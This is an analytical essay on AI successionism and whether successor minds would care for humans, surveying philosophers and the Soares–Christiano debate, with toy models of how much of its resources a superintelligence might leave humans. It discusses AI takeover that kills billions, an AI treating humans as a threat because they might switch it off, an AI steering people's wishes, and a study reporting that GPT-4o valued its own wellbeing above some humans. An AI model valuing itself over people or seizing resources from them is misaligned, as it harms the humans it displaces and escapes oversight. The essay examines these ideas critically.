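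The author says biology hardwired her preference for humans. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. This is a good reply, because an impulse does not become a value merely by being inborn. What matters is whether we endorse it on reflection. But many people endorse their love of family, and far fewer endorse their spite. The commenter's own preference for humans conflicts with other things he wants, such as more joy and more varied kinds of mind. Before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and find that it delighted him as a child at play does. He also thinks it possible that people could create beings they loved more than they love each other.

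Another commenter suggested a compromise in which people with ordinary values keep everything within a billion light years, and people with cosmic ambitions get the rest, out to 45 billion. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ordinary people would keep about one part in 90,000. If only the nearest 10 billion light years are within reach, as someone else pointed out, their share would be one part in 1,000. Either way, keeping humanity would use very little of the total, as with Bostrom's preserve in the Milky Way. A strictly impartial person would reject even that, for the reason Häggström gave, but a reflective person who gave some weight to each view would have no reason to end humanity.

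### An evolved preference

The debunking argument doesn't claim that the preference is wrong, only that nobody has good grounds for it.

1. People believe that humans matter more because natural selection disposed them to.
2. Natural selection favoured this disposition because it helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was true.
3. A belief that comes from a process unrelated to its truth is unjustified, unless there is other evidence for it.
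4. There is no other good evidence for this one.
5. So the belief that humans matter more is unjustified.

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you should no longer rely on it.

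In *Speciesism and tribalism*, Jaquet (2021) traces the intuition that humans matter more than animals to tribalism, the tendency to favour one's own group. Tribalism evolved for reasons that had nothing to do with moral truth, so it could produce true moral beliefs only by accident. It has also produced many false beliefs, including racist ones.

People may learn much of the preference for humans from those around them, as Wilks and colleagues suspect, which would be a problem for Jaquet's evolutionary argument. Jaquet could reply that society teaches people which tribe to favour, and that a social origin is no more reliable than an evolutionary one. But the argument would then depend on what people learn and why, and evolution would explain less of the preference.

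A greater difficulty is deciding where to stop discarding beliefs because of their origins. Dale and Saad point out that if we discard every belief that comes from tribalism, we may have to discard the belief that our friends and family are important. Concern for welfare also has an evolutionary explanation. Animals that minded being burned left more offspring than animals that didn't, and it is hard to think of a value that evolution explains more easily than the badness of pain. Sympathy for others presumably began with caring for offspring and cooperating with neighbours. If an evolutionary origin discredits the preference for humans, it should also discredit these values, and the impartiality argument would lose its first premise.

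Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer have tried to avoid this by arguing that evolution explains selfish values but not universal benevolence, which would not have helped anyone to reproduce. People might instead have reasoned their way from caring about a few to caring about everyone. But they would have been extending a concern they already had, and if evolution discredits the belief that one's own pain is bad, there is no justified concern to extend.

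Opponents can also turn this kind of argument on successionists. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people because it relieves psychological tensions. Someone building powerful AI who knows that it could be dangerous will want to see himself as a hero, and he can if replacing humanity would be noble. This may well explain why some engineers find the idea attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, just as tribalism doesn't show that people who prefer humans are wrong.

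The argument is strongest if moral realism is true, meaning that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. The preference for humans could then be mistaken about those facts. If values instead depend on people's attitudes, there may be nothing for it to be mistaken about. As Dale and Saad observe, nobody could debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining where they came from.

They warn, however, that reflection can still undermine people's values if realism is rejected. Suppose that what is right for people is whatever they would accept after reflecting with full information. Someone who thinks it always wrong to waste food might drop this belief on learning how it evolved, and it would then be false by her own standard. Ruth might react in the same way to the origins of her concern for humans. But she might not, just as a man who learns that evolution made him love his daughter does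 not usually start to love her less. Her reaction depends on her, and cannot be inferred from the history of her species.

### An AI that learned to debunk

Dale and Saad's main concern is how such arguments would affect AI systems. If designers train an AI to revise its values in response to good debunking arguments, it might also revise them in response to bad ones. If they train it to ignore all such arguments, they could leave it with serious moral errors, and a capable system would probably find the arguments on its own anyway. The arguments could also affect whose wishes an extrapolation includes. Dale and Saad suggest that designers might exclude people whose preferences rest thoroughly on discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders. If a preference for humans counted as such a preference, almost everyone would be excluded.

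They recommend building AIs that change their values too little rather than too much, because people can correct an AI that has kept a mistaken value, but may not survive an AI that has wrongly dropped a good one. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. One test would give its members invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral fact. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, not knowing that the person was imaginary. If the decision had to be unanimous, the parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

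### A utilitarian who distrusts human values

In *CEV: a utilitarian critique*, Brian Tomasik worries, by contrast, that reflection would leave too much of ordinary human values in place. Some people want to spread life through the universe however much it suffers, protect wild nature from interference, or create new universes in a laboratory because it would be interesting. Tomasik, who cares above all about suffering, doesn't want any of these wishes to count. Some might disappear as people learned what they involved, but he expects others to survive. People who have thought hard about abortion still disagree, which he takes as a sign that some human intuitions are irreconcilable.

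Tomasik says that CEV might be harmful on balance if it made a universe full of paperclips less likely, because such a universe might contain far less suffering than one run on humanity's extrapolated values. But he rejects moral realism and does not claim that everyone else would agree with him if they reasoned better. His objection to CEV assumes that they might not. His view is therefore weak evidence that reflection leads people to give up on humanity, even though he might welcome that result.

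In a later note, Tomasik says he has become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, because people who cooperate accept only part of what they want to avoid getting nothing. A utilitarian who reasons this way has a practical motive to let humans continue, whatever their value under his theory.

### Starting from what people already value

Tomasik does not believe in moral facts, yet he is strictly impartial because he cares only about welfare. The impartiality argument therefore does not depend on moral realism, but it works only if people share this unusual outlook or discover moral facts that require it. The debunking argument works only if moral realism is true or people would disown a preference once they learned its origin. It threatens the impartiality argument as much as the preference for humans.

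The comparison with race seems the most likely of the three to change people's minds, because most people already believe that racism is wrong. It could persuade them to give animals and artificial minds far more consideration than they do now. But people who gave up racism did not conclude that their own race should die out, and the comparison likewise gives people no reason to let those minds replace humanity.

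A commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* describes another way ordinary values might lead to replacement. Parents want their children to have good lives. If people could safely give children minds that were much less prone to misery, having a child without these changes might start to look like neglect, and after reflection most people might consider it a form of child abuse. They could reach this conclusion without believing in moral facts or caring about strangers as much as family. Their reason for replacing humans as they are now would be parental love, which is also what makes the impartiality argument so hard to accept.

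Another commenter doubted that people would remove suffering altogether. We value some painful feelings, such as those we have when we read a very sad story, and we might want our descendants to be able to have them too, perhaps with more control over when they stop. Parents might then choose children who were recognisably human and somewhat happier. But if a couple wanted an entirely ordinary child, their neighbours might still stop them from having one after thinking hard about what children deserve.

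## How successors with other values might treat humans

Parents who chose happier minds for their children would still be acting out of love, but an artificial mind, or a posthuman whose ancestors changed beyond recognition, may never have had the concern for humans that people hope would survive reflection. How these successors treated humans would then depend on what they did care about, and even successors with excellent morals could be dangerous to humans.

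### Could successors rank above humans?

Most people would kill a rat to save a child and think it right. Beings far superior to humans might be equally right to kill a human to save one of their own. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, calls such beings post-persons. They would have higher moral status than humans, meaning they would count for more in their own right. If a sheep gained the mind of an adult human, others would owe it whatever they owe a person, even if it were no kinder than before. Agar assumes that post-persons would be scrupulously moral and always treat humans as humans deserved, but he worries that humans would deserve less once post-persons existed.

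The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. In the theory he favours, a person is a being that can act on reasons and can hold itself and others to account. All beings that meet this threshold have the same status, just as a country that gives the vote to everyone over 18 doesn't give a second vote to people who are 60. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, but few of us think that the best reasoners matter more than everyone else. If someone's reasoning improved a thousandfold, Buchanan would expect them to be more capable but to have the same status as before.

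Agar replies that there could be another threshold higher up. Students in an intermediate language class vary in ability but get the same lessons, and anyone who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. All existing people might be equal in the same way, because they are all between the same two thresholds. Agar thinks the higher threshold probably exists, since he already counts three levels (rocks, animals that can feel, and persons) and doubts that the unlimited range above human reasoning contains no more. But three cases are very few, rocks hardly count as a level, and the persons who made the list put themselves at the top.

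According to Agar, humans could not describe the fourth level, because anyone who understood the reasoning it required would already qualify for it. He would therefore defer to cleverer beings who sincerely reported that it existed, just as he accepts from mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, though this still seems absurd to him. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because post-persons would gain a good deal from outranking us and we could not check their reasons, whereas mathematicians gain nothing from that equation and a patient student can follow the proof.

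McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, agrees with Buchanan that having more of the abilities people already have would probably not be enough for a higher moral status. But self-consciousness and the other abilities that raise humans above animals seem to have emerged as simpler ones developed together, and further enhancement might produce new abilities too. McMahan suggests a kind of free will that humans only think they have, or the ability to feel another being's experiences directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further, arguing that philosophers who base moral status on respect for persons, as Buchanan does, are committed to giving radically enhanced people a higher status.

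Killing someone with a higher status would take more to justify. McMahan thinks few people really believe that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the stakes. Suppose killing one ordinary person would be permissible if nothing else could prevent the murder of about a thousand other innocent people. If post-persons had richer and longer lives, saving 900 of them might be enough to justify that killing. Killing one post-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. These differences are tiny compared with the difference between humans and the animals they eat, and a human could live among post-persons without much fear.

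The status of people with severe cognitive disabilities complicates the dispute. Most of us think they have the same status as other humans, even when some animals have greater mental abilities. If so, a large gap in ability need not create a gap in status, and post-persons might not outrank us. But something else must explain why animals rank lower. Species membership is the obvious explanation, but post-persons might be a new species too, so their status could depend on how biologists classified them, which McMahan finds odd. He also says that the idea of humans sharing the top rank with any superior beings, while every animal ranks lower, "seems too congenial to be true". His suspicion is fair, but it would apply equally to post-persons who decided that they alone held the top rank.

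### What post-persons might be entitled to do

Agar expects humans to lose much more protection than McMahan's numbers imply. People think it permissible to sacrifice a few workers to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town, but such emergencies are far rarer than opportunities to benefit from someone's death. Humans already kill animals for food and medical research. Post-persons would have evolved or developed from humans, so humans might be ideal subjects for research into post-persons' diseases. Post-persons might also find uses for human bodies that nobody has thought of yet.

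Researchers may not kill a person to find a cure, however many patients it would help. This might be because the person can reason, in which case the protection would continue after post-persons arrived, or because no being has a higher moral status, in which case it would lapse. Agar favours the second explanation, because people already accept that lower beings may serve higher ones, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys. Someone who thinks those experiments are wrong will draw the opposite conclusion. Agar concludes that people should avoid creating post-persons, because nobody has a duty to create them, and if they never exist, nobody has to meet their needs.

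Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the possibility of a higher status but not to Agar's conclusion that humans would be worse off if post-persons existed. Agar draws this conclusion from the fact that rhesus monkeys are worse off because humans exist. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat humans. The right comparison, he argues, is with a world where humans treat animals only in ways that morality allows. If morality required generous compensation for any harm, animals in that world might be no worse off for having human neighbours.

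Douglas also argues that good lives for post-persons could outweigh uncompensated harms to humans. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that has only animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not obvious that the observer should leave them out. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that creating post-persons must be wrong, but it gives humans little reassurance, because they correspond to the animals in the analogy.

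Rejecting ranks would not necessarily protect humans either. In a separate commentary, Douglas (2012) describes a theory on which we should usually save a human before a dog because the human has more at stake, such as a stronger interest in continuing to live. A post-person who expected to live for ten thousand years might have more at stake than a human, and would then be saved first even though neither ranked higher.

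Humans could also lose their say in public affairs. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out that adults run political systems that exclude children and are too complicated for some cognitively disabled adults. Beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might claim the right to exclude humans too. They could look after humans very well, but humans would not outgrow their exclusion as children do.

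### Values that nobody can predict

Agar thinks humans could not describe the standard by which post-persons would outrank them. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden argues more broadly that we may have no way of knowing in advance what posthumans would be like or what they would value. He defines posthumans by their independence rather than their intelligence. Humans belong to a network that includes their tools, institutions and domestic animals, and for Roden a posthuman is a descendant of this network that has become able to live outside it and pursue its own ends, which the definition does not specify.

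Roden doubts that we can work out what every thinking being must have in common with us. People can tell apart many more shades of red than they can remember, so they don't fully know even their own experience. That makes their experience a poor basis for deciding what all minds are like. He suggests that the only way to find out what posthumans are like may be to make some or become them.

If Roden is right, we can't be confident about whether posthumans would cherish or despise humans. But we can predict some things about agents without knowing their final values. Almost any agent with large ambitions needs matter and energy, and the planet humans live on has both. Whether that puts humans in danger depends on how much the agent cares about anything that would stop it from taking those resources.

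### Near misses

Yudkowsky argues that even successors with values very close to ours could be disastrous, because value is fragile. He claims that a future that does not inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". Successors with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. If they did not care about contact with reality, they might put everyone into machines that produced pleasant illusions. If they did not care about consciousness, they might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

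The claim that human values are fragile, so that losing one could ruin the future, depends on those values working more like multiplication than addition. Suppose a future's worth is its amount of happiness multiplied by its amount of variety. With 100 units of resources, the best plan is to spend 50 on each, which gives 2,500. A successor that cared only about happiness would spend all 100 on it, and the result would be worth 0. If we add the two amounts instead, every way of dividing the resources gives 100, so ignoring variety does no harm.

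The outcome also depends on whether a value is absent or merely too weak. In the multiplication model, a successor that spent 90 on happiness and 10 on variety would achieve 900, more than a third of the maximum. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's similar objection that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather special kinds of slight difference. Each example removes a whole value. Yudkowsky sometimes makes the stronger claim that even a small change to an exact definition of happiness would quickly make the result worthless.

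Carlsmith thinks the best support for this is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. In a pub, the table with the most laughter is probably the one having the most fun. But a mind that could rearrange whole planets to maximise laughter would have many more options than people in a pub, and it might choose loudspeakers playing recorded laughter. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument is not airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the link between the measure and the real thing breaks.

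### Other people as paperclippers

Carlsmith then applies the argument to humans. Some of his friends would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of illusions in a machine. If they would still endorse this after reflection, and Yudkowsky is right about the value of such lives, they are no better than paperclip-makers from his point of view. People with different ordinary moral outlooks agree that they should give to the poor and not steal from them, but they could want very different things if they took their outlooks to extremes. A classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a utilitarian who cared only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty. Even two people who wanted bliss might disagree about which kind is best, and each would see the other's universe as a waste.

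Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to go wrong during reflection because nothing corrects them. Failed predictions can expose a false belief about the world, but they don't expose a mistaken goal. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't be equally true of people. Two people start with more similar values than a human and an AI do, but nobody has established how much similarity is enough. Someone who took the argument to its limit would trust only their present self with the future, because even reading a book could change their values slightly.

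Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He says it follows from several assumptions that people should question, and he thinks a great many humans, even with unlimited power, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. Ordinary people's values seem to overlap far more than the argument implies. A Catholic farmer and an atheist dentist would design different utopias, but both would want people in them, including their own children, and neither would want anyone to suffer for no reason. Most of what they want is also local, so the farmer can have his church without closing the dentist's surgery. They might disagree about what to do with distant galaxies, but most people have no wishes about those.

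This reply defends human successors better than artificial ones, because it relies on what the farmer and the dentist share through having bodies, families and neighbours. It also works better for people as they are than for people whose values somebody has turned into a single formula. Carlsmith notes that much of people's concern is for themselves and their own circle. If that concern survived reflection, Bob and Sally would each want the galaxies for themselves.

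In ordinary life, laws and rivals prevent anyone from having absolute power, so people rarely have to find out what their neighbours would do with it. Carlsmith thinks this is a large part of why people with different values can live together. One commenter on his essay pointed out that population growth constantly adds people who do not share our values and reduces our relative power, yet few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The commenter thought the same could be true of adding AIs, unless they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. That exception matters because humans are born helpless and spend years learning to live with everyone else, while powerful AIs might not need to. Carlsmith agrees that beings with nearly all the power and no concern for humans would probably treat them badly.

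### A little kindness

Successors might have some concern for humans, though, even if they mostly wanted something else. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, doubts that we can count on this. In one of his parables, humans meet the drones of an alien ant queen, who would like to kill them and take their resources. The humans suggest that sentient beings naturally respect one another, and the drones reply that this is a human peculiarity. Soares and Yudkowsky would welcome a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in strange ways. But they add in the book that most possible minds would not share this attitude, so a civilisation that wants variety should not hand all its power to the first powerful mind it builds.

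The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that handing over power would be a grave mistake, and he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But he objects to treating death as nearly certain. Humans kill cows for meat, but they do not kill weak creatures for arbitrarily small gains, and he thinks they would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to helping whatever weak creatures existed. If an AI devoted even a trillionth of its resources to humans, they might have decent lives. He sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would be less kind than that, since humans, the only intelligent minds we have observed, are far kinder.

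Soares and Yudkowsky attribute human kindness to many accidents of history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. Christiano thinks this list supports his own case, because if ten separate causes each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have had some causes of their own. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being considerate. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that people reward the appearance of kindness, which an AI may produce for other reasons. Christiano accepts that enough training in situations where kindness was a disadvantage could remove it.

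Soares's main reply is that there are many ways to care slightly about a weak creature, and most would not give it a good life. An AI might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers would survive. It might not know whether a baby would want to grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if he could spend the same money helping the fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI could likewise find something it would rather do for humans than what they want.

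Christiano answers that most people who are trying to help someone will stop if that person hates what they are doing. They ask what the person wants and respect the answer, without needing a complete theory of the person's extrapolated volition. This seems true of helpful humans, but it is another human habit that a different mind might lack. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI would keep people alive but warp them into something it preferred. Many people would consider that outcome no better than extinction.

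### How much a small weight buys

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth's share is small. Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius of 6,371 km, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance of 149.6 million km from the Sun. Earth therefore receives r²/4d² of the light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one part in two billion. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which he could easily afford but will not send you.

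This comparison is about someone who does not care about you. Rich people often give away much more than one part in two billion when they care about the cause. After the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million towards rebuilding it, more than a thousandth of that fortune. The LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, also draws its conclusion about superintelligences that don't care about you. Christiano could accept that conclusion and still expect superintelligences to care a little.

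Whether caring a little would be enough depends on how the agent values extra resources. Suppose it gives humans a share x of everything it controls, with weight w on how well humans do and 1 − w on its other aims. If value is linear, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, it maximises

U = w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x)

Each extra unit for humans adds w and subtracts 1 − w. When w is below one half, the loss is larger than the gain, so the best x is 0. An agent with w = 0.49 would give humans nothing, even though it cared about them almost as much as about all its other aims together.

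Now suppose that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Value is then logarithmic, and the agent maximises

U = w·ln x + (1 − w)·ln(1 − x)

The maximum is where w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), which gives x = w. If value grows with the square root of resources instead, humans get w²/(w² + (1 − w)²), or roughly w² when w is small.

| How value grows with resources | Humans' share if w = 0.3 | Humans' share if w is one millionth | Does one millionth buy the Earth's sunlight? |
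|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | No |
| Square root | 0.155 | 10⁻¹² | No |
| Logarithmic | 0.3 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes, about 2,200 times over |

The agent's other aims need not have diminishing returns. If it valued each extra paperclip as much as the last, but its concern for humans was logarithmic, it would give humans a share of w/(1 − w), which is close to w when w is small. If its concern for humans was linear and its other aims were logarithmic, humans would get nothing for any w below one half. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the agent thinks the first resources it gives humans do much more good than later ones. This is plausible, since food, warmth and a place to live matter more to humans than a second galaxy.

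The logarithmic formula is too favorable to humans in one respect. Because ln x falls without limit as x approaches 0, losing all humans counts as infinitely bad, so the agent always gives them something. Replacing ln x with ln(1 + x/s), where s is roughly the share humans need to live reasonably well, removes this assumption. If the agent's other aims are linear, it then gives humans something only if w/(1 − w) is greater than s. If humans needed only sunlight, w would have to exceed about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

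But such an agent would give up much more than sunlight by leaving the Earth intact. The Earth contains about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets in the solar system. If the agent wanted that mass as building material, this share would be five million times as large as the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth. The agent could house people elsewhere with fewer resources, though many would object. An agent that could reach a hundred billion other stars would find it much easier to be generous. If those stars were all like the Sun, a trillionth of their combined output would equal the sunlight of more than 200 million Earths. But by the time the agent could reach them, it might already have used up the solar system.

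The calculation also leaves out the danger humans could pose to the agent. They might build a rival AI or try to switch the agent off, and it could then lose far more by leaving them free than by letting them keep their sunlight. The weight w measures concern for how humans do by their own standards. An agent that put a large weight on something similar, such as beings that look like contented humans, could still leave actual humans with nothing.

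### Measured preferences of AI models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tried to measure how existing AI models weigh humans against other things. The researchers had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then found the utilities that best fitted those choices. Larger models chose more consistently. By comparing different quantities of the same good, the researchers also estimated the rates at which models would trade one good for another. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

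We cannot yet infer w from these results. The models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so a model that valued all lives equally could still appear to have a preference if it tended to break ties in one direction. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model may choose differently when it controls real resources. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the values language models express in surveys can change a good deal with how researchers present the questions.

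Even if researchers could reliably measure how a model trades some lives against others, they would not know how quickly additional resources for humans lose value to it. To estimate that, they would have to ask the model to divide a large resource, vary the resource's size, and see whether the humans' share ever fell to zero. They would also have to check whether the model divided real resources the same way when it believed that nobody could take them back.

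## How concern for humans could fade step by step

Successors might begin by giving humans a generous share of everything and later stop. A society that cared about humans could lose that concern through a long series of changes that each seemed sensible at the time, without anyone ever deciding to drop it. Its members might change their minds little by little. The concern could also fade without anyone changing their mind, if those who didn't care about humans gradually displaced those who did.

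### When values become easy to change

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes on LessWrong, worries about what would happen after people had built a superintelligent AI that wanted whatever humans want. Human values today, he says, come partly from genes and partly from culture. Genes give nearly everyone a sense of fairness and a liking for sweet food, while culture varies with time and place. Culture can move people some distance from their inherited tastes, but each new generation is born with the same tastes, which tends to pull the culture back.

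Dearnaley expects superintelligence to remove this limit within a few decades. An AI could tailor its persuasion to each listener and design drugs that raise or lower any appetite, as Ozempic already lowers hunger. If researchers knew which of your neurons represented the Golden Gate Bridge, they could rewire you to adore it, and implants could connect your brain to machines that influenced what you wanted. Genetic engineering would have the most lasting effects, because parents would pass the changes on and nothing would tend to reverse them. Dearnaley imagines a society deciding, for no good reason, that everyone should love blue cheese. Today the craze would pass, but with gene editing people could give their descendants a permanent passion for it. In the same way, they could change how widely their descendants cared about others.

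An AI that served people's wishes would also influence those wishes, even if it tried not to. Dearnaley compares this to a self-driving car programmed to go wherever a weathervane on its front points. The car's movement affects the vane, so nobody can say in advance where the car will end up.

Goal preservation does not prevent this, because the AI's goal stays the same: it wants what humans want, even as those wants change. Similarly, someone who aims to wear the latest fashions can keep that aim for life while replacing their whole wardrobe. Dearnaley points out that such an AI might even have a reason to steer people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

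Most of us might welcome the first steps. Suppose that psychopathy is largely genetic and affects 2% to 4% of people. Dearnaley predicts that a large majority would choose to edit the relevant genes out of future children, and he thinks he would agree, though the idea makes him squeamish. The AI would then serve a population in which nobody had a psychopath's wishes, so its goal would change slightly. He also considers editing people so that they could no longer see their enemies as less than human, unless those enemies had done it first. Both changes would probably make people treat each other better. But people could use the same procedure to keep making changes, and Dearnaley sees no reason to be sure that they would stop once they had removed humanity's obvious faults.

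He thinks that after a thousand such changes, people's values could barely overlap with ours. A majority might have approved each step after reflecting on it. Yet people at the beginning would reject the final society if they fully understood it, and they might be unable to say which step went wrong. He puts the chance of something like this at roughly 50%.

This number is a guess, but some mathematics supports the worry. A walker who takes random steps on a flat grid is certain to return to the starting point. In three dimensions the chance of returning is about 34%, and in eight dimensions about 7%. Values can vary in far more than eight ways, so if they changed at random they would probably never return to where they started. This would be different if something kept pulling them back, as inherited tastes do now.

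### Fifty small steps

Suppose that each step keeps 95% of the values people held just before it, and that lost values never return. The share of the original values left after n steps is 0.95ⁿ. It drops below half at the fourteenth step, and after 50 steps only 7.7% remains. No generation would see a dramatic change, because each would still share 95% of its parents' values.

If 40% of the original values are protected and each step keeps 95% of the rest, the share left after n steps is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95ⁿ, which never falls below 40%. Recovering a few lost values is a weaker safeguard. Without a protected core, if each step keeps 95% of the remaining values and restores 1% of the lost ones, the share settles at one sixth, where losses and recoveries balance.

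| | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1% of lost values return at each step | 62% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 40% protected | 76% | 45% | 40% | 40% |

The protected core helps humans only if it includes concern for them. A society could keep its ancestors' curiosity, love of music and dislike of pain, and still stop caring about humans.

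This calculation treats every value as equally likely to be lost at each step. On that assumption, concern for humans would have a 7.7% chance of surviving 50 steps. But people guard some values much more carefully than others. A society might change its taste in food and clothes many times and never stop caring about its children. Values also depend on one another. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that a society that lost only its interest in reality might pursue its other values very poorly.

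The 5% figure is also invented, and it might not stay constant. If people mostly wanted to fix a few faults, the steps would shrink as fewer faults remained. Not every loss would be bad, either. Some would come from learning that a value rested on a mistake, and earlier generations might be grateful for the correction.

Dearnaley suggests that people might stay recognisably human because a cautious civilisation would want at least some members to be able to survive as hunter-gatherers if everything collapsed. Those members would need much of the psychology that humans evolved for that life. He gives this argument little weight, because people could take a monthly pill that changed their values and return to normal when the pills ran out. He would also worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars while its values changed, since groups would change in different directions and each thing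 he cares about would probably survive in some of them. But he expects people to change themselves much faster than they can spread that far.

### Learning facts and losing values

One commenter objected that Dearnaley had confused changes in instrumental values with changes in terminal values, the things an agent values for their own sake. The commenter argued that facts give a rational agent reason to change only its instrumental values, except in odd cases such as a very large bribe. For example, a man who wants all humans to flourish but thinks a certain race is subhuman may meet some of its members and realise he was wrong. He will then start to care about their welfare, but his terminal value will be the same as before. The commenter wanted a superintelligence to lock in people's terminal values immediately and leave their instrumental values free to change.

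Dearnaley replied that people can't sort their values so neatly. Evolution made drinking feel as if it mattered for its own sake, although thirst serves to keep us alive, and he would gladly give up thirst if he could do so safely. People pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic to weaken a basic bodily desire. Many religious people also want to become better believers, which is a wish to change their terminal values. The commenter still disagreed. He considered taking Ozempic an ordinary calculation about long-term benefits, and said that anyone can find their terminal values by asking why they want something until the only answer left is that they just do.

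This test may not give a clear answer about humans. Ruth, whose wishes the AI was extrapolating, might say one day that she just cares about people, and the next that she cares about them because they can love and suffer. People who are unsure of their terminal values may change them by accident, even if the commenter is right about how a rational agent should treat its own.

Another commenter doubted that values would keep changing. If people revise their values only when they find contradictions in them, they will eventually run out of contradictions, and any remaining quirks will stay. Dearnaley answered that values also change with fashion, as skirt lengths do. He seems to be right, and this makes gene editing more worrying, because a society could make a permanent change because of a passing mood.

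### Would an AI see it coming?

The first commenter also thought that Dearnaley had assumed a very foolish AI. A superintelligence that truly shared human values would notice that the future was about to lose everything humans cared about, and it would do something about it. At the very least, it could cure a lot of diseases, stop people from building another superintelligence, and switch itself off.

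Dearnaley answered that the AI would share the values of whoever was alive at the time. If those people decided, after careful thought, to change themselves, the AI would help them do it well and then adopt their new values. A later version would have no more reason to side with its original builders than a clothes shop has to stock styles from fifty years ago. He agreed that people could probably prevent the problem if they thought about it before building such an AI, and that the AI might spot the mistake and tell them how to fix it.

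The main disagreement is over what it means for an AI to share "our" values. An AI that permanently served the people who built it would try to keep later generations from abandoning what those people wanted, while one that served each generation in turn would change along with them. But even the second AI would start by serving us, so if we would hate where these changes were leading, it should warn us while we could still choose differently.

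The warning's usefulness would depend on how far ahead the AI could forecast. Dearnaley thinks long-range forecasts of a society's values are impossible in practice, for much the same reason that nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead. A forecaster would also have to work out every discovery that superintelligent machines would make. The AI might therefore be able to tell us that our descendants' values would probably drift, but not which of the changes we were considering would start the drift.

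### Gandhi's sixth pill

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar problem for a single person in 2012, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi, who refused the pill that would make him want to kill, is now offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. Suppose he would happily take five of these pills but no more. After the fifth, the Gandhi who decides about the sixth is only 95% as reluctant to murder as the original, and he doesn't see much harm in going down to 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor slightly more willing to murder than himself, the last one will end up killing people.

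In Alexander's solution, Gandhi chooses a stopping point before he starts and sets a penalty for crossing it. He could promise to take only five pills, then give his most treasured possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander called a line like this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a conspicuous point when they have to coordinate. One reader proposed a stricter rule, that Gandhi should expect each later self to reason as he does now and so treat taking the first pill as a decision to take them all. This would keep him safe, but he would give up five million dollars he could have accepted without much danger.

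A society could also put up a fence by forbidding anyone to edit how much children care about ordinary people. A simple ban would be easier to defend than a rule that allowed a 3% reduction, because people would soon argue for 4%. But Gandhi relies on a friend who isn't taking the pills to hold him to his promise. If everyone in a society changed together, along with the AI that served them, nobody would be left to enforce the ban.

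Gandhi also knows exactly what each pill does. People's values usually change without such warning, and a limit set in advance is not much use to someone who doesn't notice crossing it.

### How well people foresee their own changes

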